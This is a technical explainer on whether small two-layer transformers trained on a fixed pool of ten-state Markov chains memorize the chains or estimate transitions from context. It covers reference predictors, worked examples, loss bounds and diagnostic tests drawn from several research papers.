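# Memorizing a Fixed Set of Markov Chains or Estimating Transitions in Context: How Pool Size and Training Time Decide

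## Setting up the experiment: a fixed pool of Markov chains

A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, reads a sequence of symbols and assigns a probability to each possible next symbol. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine its output, which then stay fixed. A trained transformer can still pick up a pattern that occurs only in the sequence it is reading (its context) and use it to predict the next symbol, an ability called in-context learning. In a large language model, it is hard to tell whether a prediction comes from the context or from something stored in the weights, because nobody can list everything the training text contained. Several research groups therefore study the question in an artificial setting, where they know exactly which random processes produced the data.

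The processes are Markov chains, which move at random among a fixed set of states, with the probability of each next state depending only on the current one. Suppose an experimenter prepares K chains, trains a small transformer on sequences from them, and then gives it a new sequence from one of them. Should the transformer predict the next state from its memory of the chains or by counting transitions in the new sequence?

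If the network has stored all K chains, it can use the sequence to work out which chain is probably running and then predict with that chain's probabilities. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, call this strategy retrieval, and Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, call it memorization. Alternatively, the network can ignore the K chains and count how often each state has followed the current one in the sequence. Park and colleagues call this inference, and Gibson and colleagues call it generalization.

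Picking out one chain among 2,048 takes only 11 bits of information, so retrieval can predict well after a fairly short stretch of sequence, but the weights must store every chain in the pool. Counting requires no stored chains but needs more data. In a sequence of 512 steps over ten states, each state appears about 51 times on average, and the network has to estimate ten separate probabilities from those occurrences. Counting works equally well on a chain from outside the pool, whereas retrieval has no matching chain to use.

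### Chains, counts and measures of error

The transition matrix T of a chain is a table whose entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability that state j follows state i. Each row covers all possible successors of one state, so it sums to one. (Gibson and colleagues write the table the other way round, with columns that sum to one.) In an example chain with two states, A and B, state A is followed by A with probability 0.9 and by B with probability 0.1, while state B is followed by A with probability 0.3 and by B with probability 0.7.

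Over a long run such a chain spends a fixed share of its time in each state, wherever it started. These shares make up the stationary distribution π, which solves

$$\pi_j = \sum_i \pi_i T_{ij}.$$

In the example the solution is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B.

Unigram statistics record how often each state occurs in a sequence, and bigram statistics record how often each pair of consecutive states occurs. The sequence A A A B B A A A A B contains seven A's and three B's. Its bigram counts are five for A to A, two for A to B, one for B to A and one for B to B. Unigram counts ignore order, so they cannot separate two chains with the same stationary distribution. A chain that picks A with probability 0.75 and B with probability 0.25 at every step, whatever the current state, has the same stationary distribution as the example chain, but bigram counts separate the two quickly. Randomly drawn chains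 with ten states practically never have exactly the same stationary distribution, so unigram counts can still identify the chain, but they need a longer sequence than bigram counts do.

The experimenter draws each row of a random transition matrix from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces lists of probabilities that sum to one, as each row must. The distribution's parameters control how even the probabilities tend to be, and when every parameter is one, all possible rows are equally likely. With ten states, the largest entry in such a row averages 0.29 and the smallest 0.01, so a typical state has a few likely successors but no certain one.

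Two related quantities measure error. Cross-entropy loss, which training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the state that actually came next, averaged over positions and sequences. KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_j p_j \log \frac{p_j}{q_j}.$$

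KL(p‖q) equals zero only when p and q agree, and it is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. If p holds the true next-state probabilities and q the predicted ones, the expected cross-entropy loss is the entropy of p plus KL(p‖q). No predictor can remove the entropy, because the next state remains random even to someone who knows the chain exactly. Rows drawn from the flat Dirichlet distribution over ten states have an average entropy of 1.93 nats, while assigning probability one tenth to every state gives a loss of 2.30 nats. Even a perfect predictor therefore improves on uniform guessing by only about 0.4 nats on average, so small differences between loss curves can be meaningful.

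In the two-state example, a predictor that uses the stationary distribution and ignores the current state has a loss about 0.17 nats per step higher than one that uses the transition matrix. This gap is a KL divergence, which is not symmetric, and swapping the two distributions gives 0.18. The order matters when reading results because training on cross-entropy reduces KL(truth‖prediction), whereas Park and colleagues report KL(prediction‖truth) as the error.

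### The network

Both studies train a transformer with two layers, each with an attention block followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. The network first turns each state into a vector of 64 numbers, its embedding. This is the initial value of the residual stream, a vector at each position that every block reads and adds its output to. An attention block moves information between positions. At each position, it forms a query vector, compares it with key vectors from that position and every earlier one, converts the match scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted average of those positions' value vectors to the stream. An MLP block works on each position separately. It expands the vector to 256 numbers, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to 64. After the second layer, a linear map turns the final vector into ten scores, one per state, and softmax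 converts the scores into probabilities.

The network needs a second layer to use bigrams. Only attention moves information between positions, so one attention block must look at the preceding state and a later block must gather those pairs from across the sequence. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained a one-layer transformer on a related task and found that it never reached the bigram solution. Gibson and colleagues describe the two-layer network with MLPs as the simplest design that experiments had shown to produce both retrieval and inference, each in a unigram and a bigram version.

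### The procedure

1. Choose the number of states and the pool size K. Draw K transition matrices, every row independently from the flat Dirichlet distribution, and freeze them. This set is the pool, and it does not change again.
2. For each training sequence, pick one matrix from the pool at random.
3. Draw the first state from that matrix's stationary distribution. Then draw each further state from the row of the matrix that belongs to the current state, until the sequence has its full length.
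4. Have the network predict every next state in the sequence, average the cross-entropy loss over a batch of sequences, update the weights, and throw the batch away.
5. At chosen points in training, test the network on new sequences from chains in the pool (seen chains) and on sequences from newly drawn matrices (unseen chains).

The vocabulary consists of the ten states, with no chain labels or separators, so the network can infer which chain is running only from the sequence itself.

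The set of matrices is fixed, but the sequences are new at every training step. With ten states and 512 positions there are $10^{512}$ possible sequences, so repeats are practically impossible. A network that memorizes here therefore stores transition matrices rather than training sequences, and it still has to infer from each new sequence which matrix applies. Since every training batch is fresh data, there is no gap between training and test error on seen chains, and the only gap left to measure is between seen and unseen chains.

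The papers call these two tests in-distribution and out-of-distribution. The second label can mislead, because the unseen chains come from the same Dirichlet distribution as the K chains in the pool. Passing the second test shows that a network does not depend on the particular matrices in the pool. A separate experiment is needed to test whether it can handle very different kinds of chains.

To score a network on a test chain, Park and colleagues reconstruct the transition matrix that its predictions imply. They draw ten sequences from the chain, each with a context length of 400 and each ending in a different state. The ten predicted distributions then fill the ten rows of an estimated matrix $\hat{T}$, which they compare with the true matrix $T^*$, weighting each row by how often the chain visits that state:

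$$\sum_i \pi^*_i \sum_j \hat{T}_{ij} \log \frac{\hat{T}_{ij}}{T^*_{ij}}.$$

They average the result over 30 repetitions. Gibson and colleagues use a simpler measure of performance on unseen chains, the cross-entropy loss on sequences from newly drawn matrices.

### Settings of the two main studies

Park and colleagues posted their paper in December 2024 and published it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. Gibson and colleagues followed in April 2026 with a paper that reproduced those results and also studied the network's internal mechanisms. The two papers' main settings are similar but not identical.

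| Setting | Park and colleagues | Gibson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| States | 10 | 10 |
| Pool sizes K | 4 to 2,048, in powers of two | 8 to 1,024, in powers of two (main sweep) |
| Sequence length | 512 | 256; 1,024 where the network predicts only the state after the full sequence |
| Network | 2 layers, width 64 | 2 layers, width 64 |
| Choice of chain | unequal random weights | uniform |
| Optimizer | AdamW, learning rate 0.0006 | AdamW, learning rate 0.001 |
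| Batch size | 128 sequences | 128 sequences |
| Training steps | 107,978 | 1,000,000 |

AdamW is a standard variant of gradient descent, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Park and colleagues derived their unusual number of training steps from a fixed compute budget. They also tried batches of 64 and 256 sequences and a learning rate that rises at the start and falls at the end, and saw no significant change. Training took only 3.5 hours with five runs sharing one Nvidia A100 graphics processor.

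Over a full run, Park and colleagues' network sees about 13.8 million sequences, or 7 billion states. Even with the largest pool, each chain gets around 6,700 sequences on average, more than enough to estimate any transition matrix accurately. Gibson and colleagues' network sees 128 million sequences, or 125,000 per chain with a pool of 1,024. The amount of data therefore doesn't limit memorization in either case. The open questions are whether the weights can hold all the matrices and how long gradient descent takes to store them.

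In a 256-step sequence each state occurs about 26 times, half as often as in a 512-step sequence. With fewer transitions to count, a network that estimates them from the context is less accurate, so retrieval has a larger advantage on seen chains.

The two studies also choose chains differently. Park and colleagues draw the probability of picking each chain from a flat Dirichlet distribution, which makes some chains common and others very rare. In a pool of 2,048, the most common chain would supply about 55,000 sequences over the run on average, and the rarest about three. The effective number of chains, measured as the inverse of the sum of their squared shares, is roughly half the pool size. Park and colleagues report that the precise weights had no interesting effects in their experiments. Even so, a pool of 128 in their paper is not quite as varied as a pool of 128 in Gibson and colleagues'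 paper, where every chain is equally likely, so we should not expect the boundaries in the two studies to match exactly.

Gibson and colleagues refined the setup by nesting the pools within each sweep, so that each pool contains every matrix from the smaller ones. A change in behaviour between K = 64 and K = 128 therefore cannot be due to a luckier draw of the first 64 matrices.

### How much there is to memorize

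A transition matrix over ten states has 100 entries, but the last entry of each row follows from the other nine, so only 90 are free. To memorize a pool of K chains, a network would therefore have to reproduce 90K numbers. The network described by Gibson and colleagues has about 91,400 weights. The embedding and the final linear map have 640 each, and each of the two layers has 12,288 in its query, key and value matrices and 32,768 in its MLP. Park and colleagues' network has the same depth, width and fourfold MLP expansion, so its size should be of the same order.

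| Pool size K | Free numbers in the pool | Share of about 91,400 weights |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 360 | 0.4% |
| 64 | 5,760 | 6% |
| 128 | 11,520 | 13% |
| 1,024 | 92,160 | 101% |
| 2,048 | 184,320 | 202% |

The two totals are equal at a pool of about 1,015 chains. This figure is only a rough guide. A network can lower its loss with approximate probabilities, so one weight might encode several table entries. On the other hand, the network needs some weights to read the sequence and pick the chain, and gradient descent may not find an efficient way to store the tables in the rest. Capacity is less of a concern for small pools. A hundred chains amount to 9,000 numbers, about a tenth of the number of weights, so if a network trained on such a pool does not use retrieval, lack of capacity is unlikely to be the reason.

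### Where the design came from

The finite pool comes from a study of linear regression, *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023), which trained transformers on tasks that were each defined by a hidden vector of eight numbers. The network received up to 16 example pairs, each a random input and a noisy output that depended on the input and the hidden vector, and had to predict the output for the next input. Earlier work on this problem had drawn a new hidden vector for every sequence. Raventós and colleagues instead drew a limited set of vectors once, reused it throughout training with fresh inputs and noise, and varied the size of the set.

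Regression was attractive because the ideal predictor could be calculated under two assumptions. If the training vectors are known, the best predictor for the training tasks averages them, weighting each by how well it fits the examples in the context. If only the overall distribution of the vectors is known, the best predictor for new tasks is ridge regression, a standard statistical method. With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the first predictor and did badly on new tasks. As the number of training tasks grew, its behaviour moved towards ridge regression.

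To find where the change happens, Raventós and colleagues trained on more sequences while keeping the number of tasks fixed. Below a threshold number of tasks, the extra data pushed the network towards memorizing the tasks. Above it, the extra data brought the predictions closer to ridge regression, even though ridge regression has a higher loss on the training tasks than the predictor that knows the vectors. The threshold lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks for their main network and between 2,048 and 4,096 for a smaller one.

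Two checks support reading this as a real change of method. If the network were only storing the tasks imprecisely, a blurred version of the memorizing predictor should match it. The network beat that predictor on new tasks, even when Raventós and colleagues chose the amount of blur to suit those tasks. They also trained the smaller network four times longer, for two million steps, and the threshold did not move. This is weaker evidence, because the learning rate falls towards the end of training by design, so a late return to memorization might have had too little time to appear. Below the threshold they did see a reversal, with predictions first approaching ridge regression and later drifting away from it.

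The Markov chains come from earlier work that used an unlimited pool. Edelman and colleagues drew a new transition matrix for every training sequence, mostly with two or three states, sampling its rows from the flat Dirichlet distribution and the starting state from the stationary distribution. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) classes this as a study that assumes unlimited data. Because no chain ever returns, memorizing one doesn't help, and a model can succeed only by counting transitions in the context. The two-layer transformers learned to do this in stages. Their predictions were uniform at first, then followed the unigram statistics of the context for a long stretch, then changed abruptly to the bigram statistics, after which the loss came close to the best achievable. The circuit responsible is a statistical induction head, a pair of attention layers that finds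 earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what followed them.

The unigram stage seems to delay learning of the bigram solution rather than help it. When Edelman and colleagues changed the training chains so that unigram counts carried no useful signal, the networks learned the bigram solution much faster, even when tested on the original kind of chain. So a partial solution can delay a better one even where memorization is impossible, and a finite pool adds memorization as another competing solution.

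Park and colleagues kept Edelman and colleagues' task of predicting a Markov chain from its own history, but drew the chains from a pool whose size, K, they could set, as Raventós and colleagues had done for regression. Edelman and colleagues had used an endless supply of new chains. With a pool of four, a model can easily store every chain and predict the seen chains almost perfectly by retrieval. As K grows towards infinity, the experiment approaches Edelman and colleagues' setup, and memorizing individual chains no longer helps.

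## Computing the four reference predictors

A reference predictor is a formula that turns a context into a probability for every possible next state. It needs no training. The experimenter knows the pool and the distribution it came from, so they can compute each strategy's ideal output on any sequence and compare it with a trained network's output to tell which strategy the network follows. Park and colleagues define four such formulas, and Gibson and colleagues use the same four with small changes.

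In all the formulas, the context is a sequence $x_1, \dots, x_t$ over $C$ possible states, and the current state is $i = x_t$. The unigram count $n_j$ is the number of times state $j$ occurs in the context. The bigram count $m_{ij}$ is the number of times $j$ directly follows $i$, and $m_i = \sum_j m_{ij}$ is the number of earlier visits to state $i$. The current visit is not counted because the formula has yet to predict its successor.

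### Inference: counting in the context

Unigram inference gives each state its share of the context:

$$\hat{p}(j) = \frac{n_j}{t}.$$

The current state has no influence on this prediction. Bigram inference does the same count only over the states that followed earlier visits to the current one, and adds one to every count:

$$\hat{p}(j) = \frac{m_{ij} + 1}{m_i + C}.$$

The added ones are pseudo-counts. Without them, a transition that hasn't occurred yet would get probability zero, and its first occurrence would produce an infinite loss. With 512 steps and 100 possible transitions, each transition occurs only about five times on average, so rarer transitions may be missing for most of the sequence.

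The one added to each count comes from the flat Dirichlet prior, which makes every possible row equally likely. After the context has shown $m_{ij}$ transitions from i to each j, the posterior density of a row is proportional to the product of its entries, each raised to the power of its count. This is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters $m_{ij}+1$, and its mean is the bigram inference formula. If the prior parameter were α instead of one, the same derivation would add α to each count, as *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) notes for chains that look back any number of steps. The rows are drawn independently, so transitions out of one state carry no information about another state's row, and pooling counts across rows would only add noise.

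Unigram inference has no equally clean derivation, because it estimates the stationary distribution of a random chain, and nobody has a formula for how these distributions vary across chains. Gibson and colleagues approximate that variation with a flat Dirichlet distribution, which turns the formula into $(n_j+1)/(t+C)$. The approximation is loose. For random ten-state chains, a stationary share has a standard deviation of about 0.03 around its mean of 0.1, compared with 0.09 for an entry of a flat Dirichlet row. A better-matched formula would stay closer to 0.1 in short contexts, but the difference hardly matters in a context of several hundred states.

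### Retrieval: weighing the stored chains

The retrieval predictors take the K matrices in the pool, $T^{(1)}, \dots, T^{(K)}$, as given and use the context only to weight them. The calculation has three steps.

1. For each stored chain k, compute the likelihood $L_k$, the probability that this chain would have produced the context.
2. Multiply each likelihood by the probability $p_k$ of picking that chain in training, then divide by the total so that the weights sum to one.
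3. Take row i of every stored matrix and average these rows with the weights.

As a formula, the prediction is

$$\hat{p}(j) = \sum_{k} w_k\, T^{(k)}_{ij}, \qquad w_k = \frac{p_k L_k}{\sum_{l} p_l L_l}.$$

Bigram retrieval uses the chain's true likelihood, which multiplies the probability of the first state by the probabilities of all the transitions:

$$L_k = \pi^{(k)}_{x_1} \prod_{s=2}^{t} T^{(k)}_{x_{s-1} x_s}.$$

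Unigram retrieval replaces this by the product of the stationary shares of the states in the context:

$$L_k = \prod_{s=1}^{t} \pi^{(k)}_{x_s}.$$

Unigram retrieval scores the chains as if the states were independent draws, so it ignores their order. It still uses the current state in the third step, because it predicts with a row of a transition matrix. Unigram inference, by contrast, predicts the same distribution whatever the current state is. Park and colleagues also tried two variants that retrieve a chain, by unigrams or by bigrams, and then predict its stationary distribution, but dropped them because they contributed little to explaining the behaviour of trained networks.

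Bigram retrieval is best computed by adding logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. Each transition in a typical ten-state chain contributes a factor of about $e^{-1.93}$, so the likelihood of a 512-state sequence is around $10^{-428}$, far below the smallest positive number that double precision can represent. The logarithm of $L_k$ depends on the sequence only through the first state and the 100 bigram counts, each multiplied by the logarithm of the matching table entry. Subtracting the largest log score before exponentiating gives the weights without underflow.

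### One Bayesian formula with two choices

All four predictors are versions of a single recipe. Start with a prior, which says how probable each transition matrix was before the sequence began. Update it with the context by Bayes' rule, and average the relevant row over the updated distribution:

$$\hat{p}(j) = \int T_{ij}\; P(T \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)\; dT.$$

The predictors differ in their prior over transition matrices and in which statistic of the context they use for the update. If the prior puts all its probability on the K matrices in the pool, the integral becomes the weighted sum used in retrieval. If the prior is the whole Dirichlet distribution and the update uses bigrams, the integral gives the add-one formula.

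| Predictor | Name in Park and colleagues | Name in Gibson and colleagues | Prior | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram retrieval | Uni-Ret | 1-Mem | the K chains in the pool | how often each state occurs |
| Bigram retrieval | Bi-Ret | 2-Mem | the K chains in the pool | how often each transition occurs |
| Unigram inference | Uni-Inf | 1-Gen | a Dirichlet distribution over state shares | how often each state occurs |
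| Bigram inference | Bi-Inf | 2-Gen | the Dirichlet distribution over whole matrices | how often each transition occurs |

Other papers make the same distinction between priors. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, use a memorizing predictor with a discrete prior over the seen tasks and a generalizing predictor with a continuous prior over the distribution they come from. They apply both to regression, classification and drawing balls from urns. Successive draws from an urn are independent, so bigrams carry no extra information and two predictors are enough. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, describe retrieval as looking up the current state's row in each stored task and mixing the results. Their alternative uses the same formula with an uninformative prior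 over all possible tasks.

Raventós and colleagues called their regression networks' behaviour at high task diversity "non-Bayesian" because the predictions did not match the Bayes-optimal answer for the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that those predictions are Bayes-optimal for the distribution the tasks were drawn from. Both descriptions are correct and differ only in which prior they use as the standard.

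Because the pool is a sample from the Dirichlet distribution, the two priors become harder to tell apart as K grows. With 2,048 stored chains and a context of two or three transitions, hundreds of chains still fit the context, and averaging over them comes close to integrating over all possible chains. Bigram retrieval and bigram inference therefore give nearly the same predictions until the context is long enough that only a few stored chains have any significant weight.

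### A worked example

Suppose the pool holds two chains on the states 1 and 2. From either state, chain A stays with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1, while chain B stays with probability 0.2 and switches with probability 0.8. Each training sequence is equally likely to come from either chain. The context is 1 1 1 2 2 2, and we want the probability that the next state is 2.

Unigram inference counts three 2s among six states and answers 0.5.

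Unigram retrieval compares the stationary distributions of the two chains. Both chains are symmetric between the two states, so each chain spends half its time in each state, and the six states have likelihood $0.5^6$ under both. The weights therefore remain at one half each, and the predicted probability of staying is the average of the two staying probabilities, $(0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55$.

Bigram inference uses the two earlier visits to state 2 that have a successor. The chain stayed in state 2 both times, so the estimated probability of staying is $(2+1)/(2+2) = 0.75$. Without pseudo-counts, the estimate would be 1 after only two observations.

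Bigram retrieval uses all five transitions, four stays and one switch. Chain A gives them probability $0.9^4 \times 0.1 = 0.0656$, and chain B gives them $0.2^4 \times 0.8 = 0.0013$. The first state has probability one half under both chains, so it cancels. Chain A therefore gets a weight of $0.0656/(0.0656+0.0013) = 0.981$, and the predicted probability of another stay is $0.981 \times 0.9 + 0.019 \times 0.2 = 0.887$.

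| Predictor | Probability of staying in state 2 |
|---|---|
| Unigram inference | 0.50 |
| Unigram retrieval | 0.55 |
| Bigram inference | 0.75 |
| Bigram retrieval | 0.89 |

If chain A produced the sequence, the true value is 0.9, and bigram retrieval comes closest because it uses evidence from the whole context. The transitions out of state 1 help identify which of two known matrices is running, although they give no information about the row for state 2 in a freshly drawn matrix. Two more 1s at the start of the context would raise bigram retrieval's prediction to 0.899 and leave bigram inference at 0.75.

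### Why longer contexts hurt retrieval on an unseen chain

Now suppose the context comes from a third chain, outside the pool, that stays with probability 0.55. Before the first transition, bigram retrieval gives chains A and B equal weight and predicts 0.55, the correct value. Every later transition moves the prediction away from 0.55, because bigram retrieval can only shift weight between two wrong chains.

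A stay is 4.5 times as likely under A as under B, and a switch is 8 times as likely under B as under A, so the evidence balances when 58% of the transitions are stays. The unseen chain produces 55%, so over a long context the weight shifts to B and the prediction approaches 0.2. The drift is slow at first. After 100 transitions, about one context in four still favours A by chance, and in those the prediction moves towards 0.9 instead. After 1,000 transitions, only about 3% still favour A. The error, measured as the KL divergence of the prediction from the truth, rises from zero to about 0.30 nats per step. Bigram inference starts with a prediction of 0.5 and converges to 0.55.

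Bayes' rule favors the stored chain with the smallest KL divergence from the true chain. Here that is B, at 0.30 nats against 0.41 for A, even though the true staying probability of 0.55 is exactly halfway between A's 0.9 and B's 0.2. More context makes the choice of B more certain but does not bring B any closer to the true chain. Unigram retrieval keeps predicting 0.55 on this chain however long the context, but only because it cannot distinguish A from B.

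The example depends on the pool being sparse. A pool of a hundred two-state chains would almost certainly include one with staying probabilities near 0.55, and then a longer context would help. With ten states, a larger pool no longer solves the problem, as Park and colleagues showed. They drew a new transition matrix and measured its KL divergence from the average of the distribution and from the nearest member of a large set of random matrices, repeating this 30 times for various numbers of states. With two states, the nearest member was closer than the average. As the number of states increased, the distance to the nearest member grew much faster than the distance to the average, and enlarging the set changed this only slightly.

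For ten states, the average of the Dirichlet distribution is the uniform row, which gives every state probability one tenth. By a hand calculation, a random row lies on average 0.37 nats from the uniform row and 0.90 nats from another random row, so an arbitrary stored chain predicts much worse than the uniform row. Even in a pool of 2,048 chains, the closest one lies roughly 0.5 nats from the truth, because a good match has to fit ten rows of ten probabilities at once. On an unseen chain, the error of retrieval therefore rises from about 0.37 nats, when the prediction is a nearly uniform average over the pool, to about 0.5 nats once the context has singled out the closest chain.

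Over a full 512-state sequence these errors add up to well over 200 nats.

### Which predictor has the lowest training loss

On seen chains the comparison reverses, and the size of the difference matters for what follows. The useful measure is the excess loss, which is the KL divergence left after subtracting the unavoidable entropy from the loss. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, call it regret.

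For bigram retrieval there is a simple upper limit. Multiplying its successive predictions gives the probability it assigns to the whole sequence, and that probability is the average of the K chains' likelihoods. The average includes the true chain's likelihood with weight 1/K and cannot be smaller than that one term. So retrieval gives the sequence at least 1/K of the probability that the true chain gives it, and its excess loss over the entire sequence, however long, is at most

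$$\ln K.$$

The limit on bigram retrieval's total excess loss is 1.4 nats with 4 chains and 7.6 nats with 2,048. In the worked example, chain A gives the five transitions probability 0.0656 and retrieval gives them 0.0334, so retrieval's excess loss is 0.67 nats, just under the limit of ln 2 = 0.69. Park and colleagues pick their chains with unequal probabilities, which replaces ln K by $-\ln p_k$ for chain k. Averaged over their random weights, this limit is about 7.2 nats for the largest pool. Retrieval's excess loss is around 0.37 nats per step at first, and at that rate it would reach the largest pool's limit in about twenty steps. After that, retrieval predicts almost as well as the true matrix.

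Bigram inference has no such limit, because it must estimate every row from scratch in every sequence. On the first visit to a state it predicts one tenth for everything and loses 0.37 nats on average. After m visits, each estimated probability has a sampling variance of $p_j(1-p_j)/m$. For small errors, the KL divergence is half the sum of the squared errors, each divided by $p_j$, so the expected excess loss is

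$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \frac{1-p_j}{m} = \frac{9}{2m}.$$

Each of the nine free probabilities in a row adds about 1/(2m) to the loss. This approximation overestimates the loss when m is small, because pseudo-counts limit the error in the estimated probabilities. The exact average is easy to compute because, under a flat Dirichlet prior, all combinations of counts with the same total are equally likely.

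| Earlier visits to the current state | Exact average excess loss (nats) | 9/(2m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.374 | none |
| 10 | 0.199 | 0.450 |
| 25 | 0.118 | 0.180 |
| 51 | 0.069 | 0.088 |

Summing the exact values over 51 visits gives 7.4 nats per state, or about 74 nats for all ten states in a 512-state sequence. Real chains visit some states more often than others, which lowers the total by one or two nats. These totals are this reference's own estimates. The same calculation covers the main settings of both studies.

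| | Gibson and colleagues | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence length | 256 | 512 |
| Largest pool (main sweep) | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Bigram retrieval, total excess loss | at most 6.9 nats | at most 7.6 nats |
| Bigram inference, total excess loss | about 51 nats | about 74 nats |
| Bigram retrieval, per prediction | at most 0.03 nats | at most 0.015 nats |
| Bigram inference, per prediction | about 0.20 nats | about 0.15 nats |

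Because of estimation error, bigram inference misses about two fifths of the possible improvement over uniform guessing in the longer sequences, and more than half in the shorter ones. Retrieval misses a few per cent. The pool would need around $10^{32}$ chains for ln K to reach 74 nats.

Even then, retrieval would not be worse. Training sequences come from the pool, so the pool is the correct prior for them, and no predictor that sees only the context can have a lower expected loss than Bayesian prediction with the correct prior. Feder and Urbanke state this result for sources whose parameters change with every sequence, and it also applies to a finite pool, where the prior consists of K separate matrices. With an extremely large pool, retrieval's advantage would shrink towards zero because its predictions would approach those of bigram inference.

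Feder and Urbanke also measured how much a narrow prior helps a trained network. They trained one two-layer transformer on coins that land on one with probability either 0.2 or 0.8, and another on coins with any bias between 0 and 1. They tested both on the same sequences from the 0.2 and 0.8 coins. Over 256 predictions, the total loss of the network trained on two biases was 2.293 bits lower than the other's, and the corresponding Bayesian predictors differed by 2.290 bits. Having to identify which of two coins is in use adds at most one bit to the loss, while having to estimate an unknown bias adds more as the sequence gets longer. The test is a small version of the comparison between retrieval and inference, and it shows that gradient descent can achieve almost exactly the advantage that a small set of possibilities offers, at least when there are only two.

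Both unigram predictors do worse than bigram retrieval on the training data. Unigram inference ignores the current state, so its excess loss settles at roughly 0.33 nats per prediction however long the context is. Unigram retrieval needs longer contexts because state frequencies provide less than 0.1 nats of evidence per step for telling two random ten-state chains apart, compared with about 0.9 for transitions. Gibson and colleagues computed the losses for a pool of 128 chains and found that bigram retrieval comes close to its final accuracy at contexts of about 100 states, while unigram retrieval needs about 1,000. Bigram inference catches up with bigram retrieval only at around 10,000 states.

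At a context length of 256, Gibson and colleagues found that the loss of unigram retrieval rises with the pool size K, because more chains have similar stationary distributions, while the other three losses stay nearly flat. As a result, unigram retrieval beats bigram inference for small pools and loses to it for large ones. Bigram retrieval has a lower loss than both across the range of pool sizes that either study used. If a network could use only unigram retrieval or bigram inference, the training loss alone could explain a switch from memorizing to counting.

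Trained networks still follow bigram inference at some pool sizes, even though a network that minimized the training loss perfectly would always use bigram retrieval. Wurgaft and colleagues observe the same thing in their three tasks, where the memorizing predictor almost always has the lower training loss, and they attribute generalization to a tradeoff between loss and complexity. Gibson and colleagues add that their ranking holds for ideal predictors with unlimited memory. A real network with limited room for K matrices might retrieve so imprecisely at large K that counting transitions in the context gives it a lower loss.

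## Testing which predictor a trained model follows

A trained network outputs ten probabilities at each position, and more than one of the four formulas can come close to them, so Park et al. and Gibson et al. combine several measurements. It makes sense to begin with those that take little compute and need only the transition matrices, before using the reference predictors.

### Error on seen and unseen chains

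Both inference predictors ignore the pool, so a network that follows either of them has the same average error on seen and unseen chains. Retrieval has much lower error on seen chains than on unseen ones, so a large gap between the two is good evidence that the network follows retrieval.

A gap of zero is harder to interpret because unigram inference, bigram inference, and an untrained network that assigns one tenth to every state all produce it. The experimenter also has to look at the size of the error. By a hand calculation, uniform guessing on ten-state chains gives a KL divergence of about 0.53 nats in the direction that Park and colleagues report and 0.37 nats in the direction that training reduces.

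Plotting the error of each reference predictor as a horizontal line beside the network's curve helps show which predictor the network follows. Gibson and colleagues found plateaus in the training loss close to these lines. But quite different predictions can have the same average error. Park and colleagues gave digits from a ten-state Markov chain to three sizes of Llama 3.1, a family of general-purpose language models, without mentioning that the digits came from a Markov process. The models' error lay between those of unigram and bigram inference. Either a blend of the two predictors or imprecise counting of bigrams would give that result.

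A model can also change strategy with little effect on its error on seen chains. In one of Park and colleagues' runs, the emergence of bigram inference changed the seen-chain error only slightly but the unseen-chain error much more.

Park and colleagues tested networks on a chain very different from those in training. They gave the networks a context that repeats the states 0, 1, 2 and had them continue it by always choosing the most probable state. A network in the unigram inference phase predicted the same distribution whatever the last state was. When bigram inference dominated, the network continued the pattern with 100% accuracy. After further training, bigram retrieval took over and accuracy fell to one third, because the network followed the stored chain with the most similar transitions. The test used only one pattern, so it illustrates the difference between the strategies but doesn't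 measure how widely each one generalizes.

### Shuffling the context

Shuffling the states of a context keeps the unigram counts and destroys the information in the transitions. A network that uses only unigrams should predict as before, and one that uses bigrams should get worse. Park and colleagues turn this into a score between zero and one:

$$\text{bigram use} = \mathrm{clip}\left(\left\langle \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\hat T_{\text{shuffled}}\,\|\,T^*) - \mathrm{KL}(\hat T\,\|\,T^*)}{\mathrm{KL}(T^*_{\text{stationary}}\,\|\,T^*)}\right\rangle,\, 0,\, 1\right).$$

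Here $\hat T$ is the matrix implied by the network's predictions, and every row of $T^*_{\text{stationary}}$ is the true chain's stationary distribution. The angle brackets denote an average over sequences from seen chains, and the clip sets values below zero to zero and values above one to one. The denominator is the error of a perfect unigram predictor, so the score measures how much shuffling worsens the predictions relative to that error. The shuffle should leave the last state in place, since that state determines which row the network is predicting.

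In the two-state chain from the first section, A stays with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.7. With a long context, bigram inference has almost no error before the shuffle. After the shuffle, the states look like independent draws, so it predicts the stationary distribution. Its error rises to 0.18 nats, which equals the denominator, so its score is one. Unigram inference has an error of 0.18 nats before and after the shuffle, so its score is zero.

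A network that averages the two predictions equally scores about 0.73. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance from the truth, so halving the distance removes about three quarters of the error. The score therefore doesn't measure the share of bigram inference in the network's behaviour.

Bigram retrieval can score too high or too low. On a shuffled context it may settle on a wrong stored chain, which typically adds around 0.9 nats to the loss with ten states, more than predicting from the stationary distribution does. The ratio then exceeds one, and the clip hides the excess. Shuffling also preserves the state frequencies, which in a very small pool, such as one of four chains, may be enough to identify the right chain. The network then predicts well from a shuffled context, and its score falls even though it uses bigrams.

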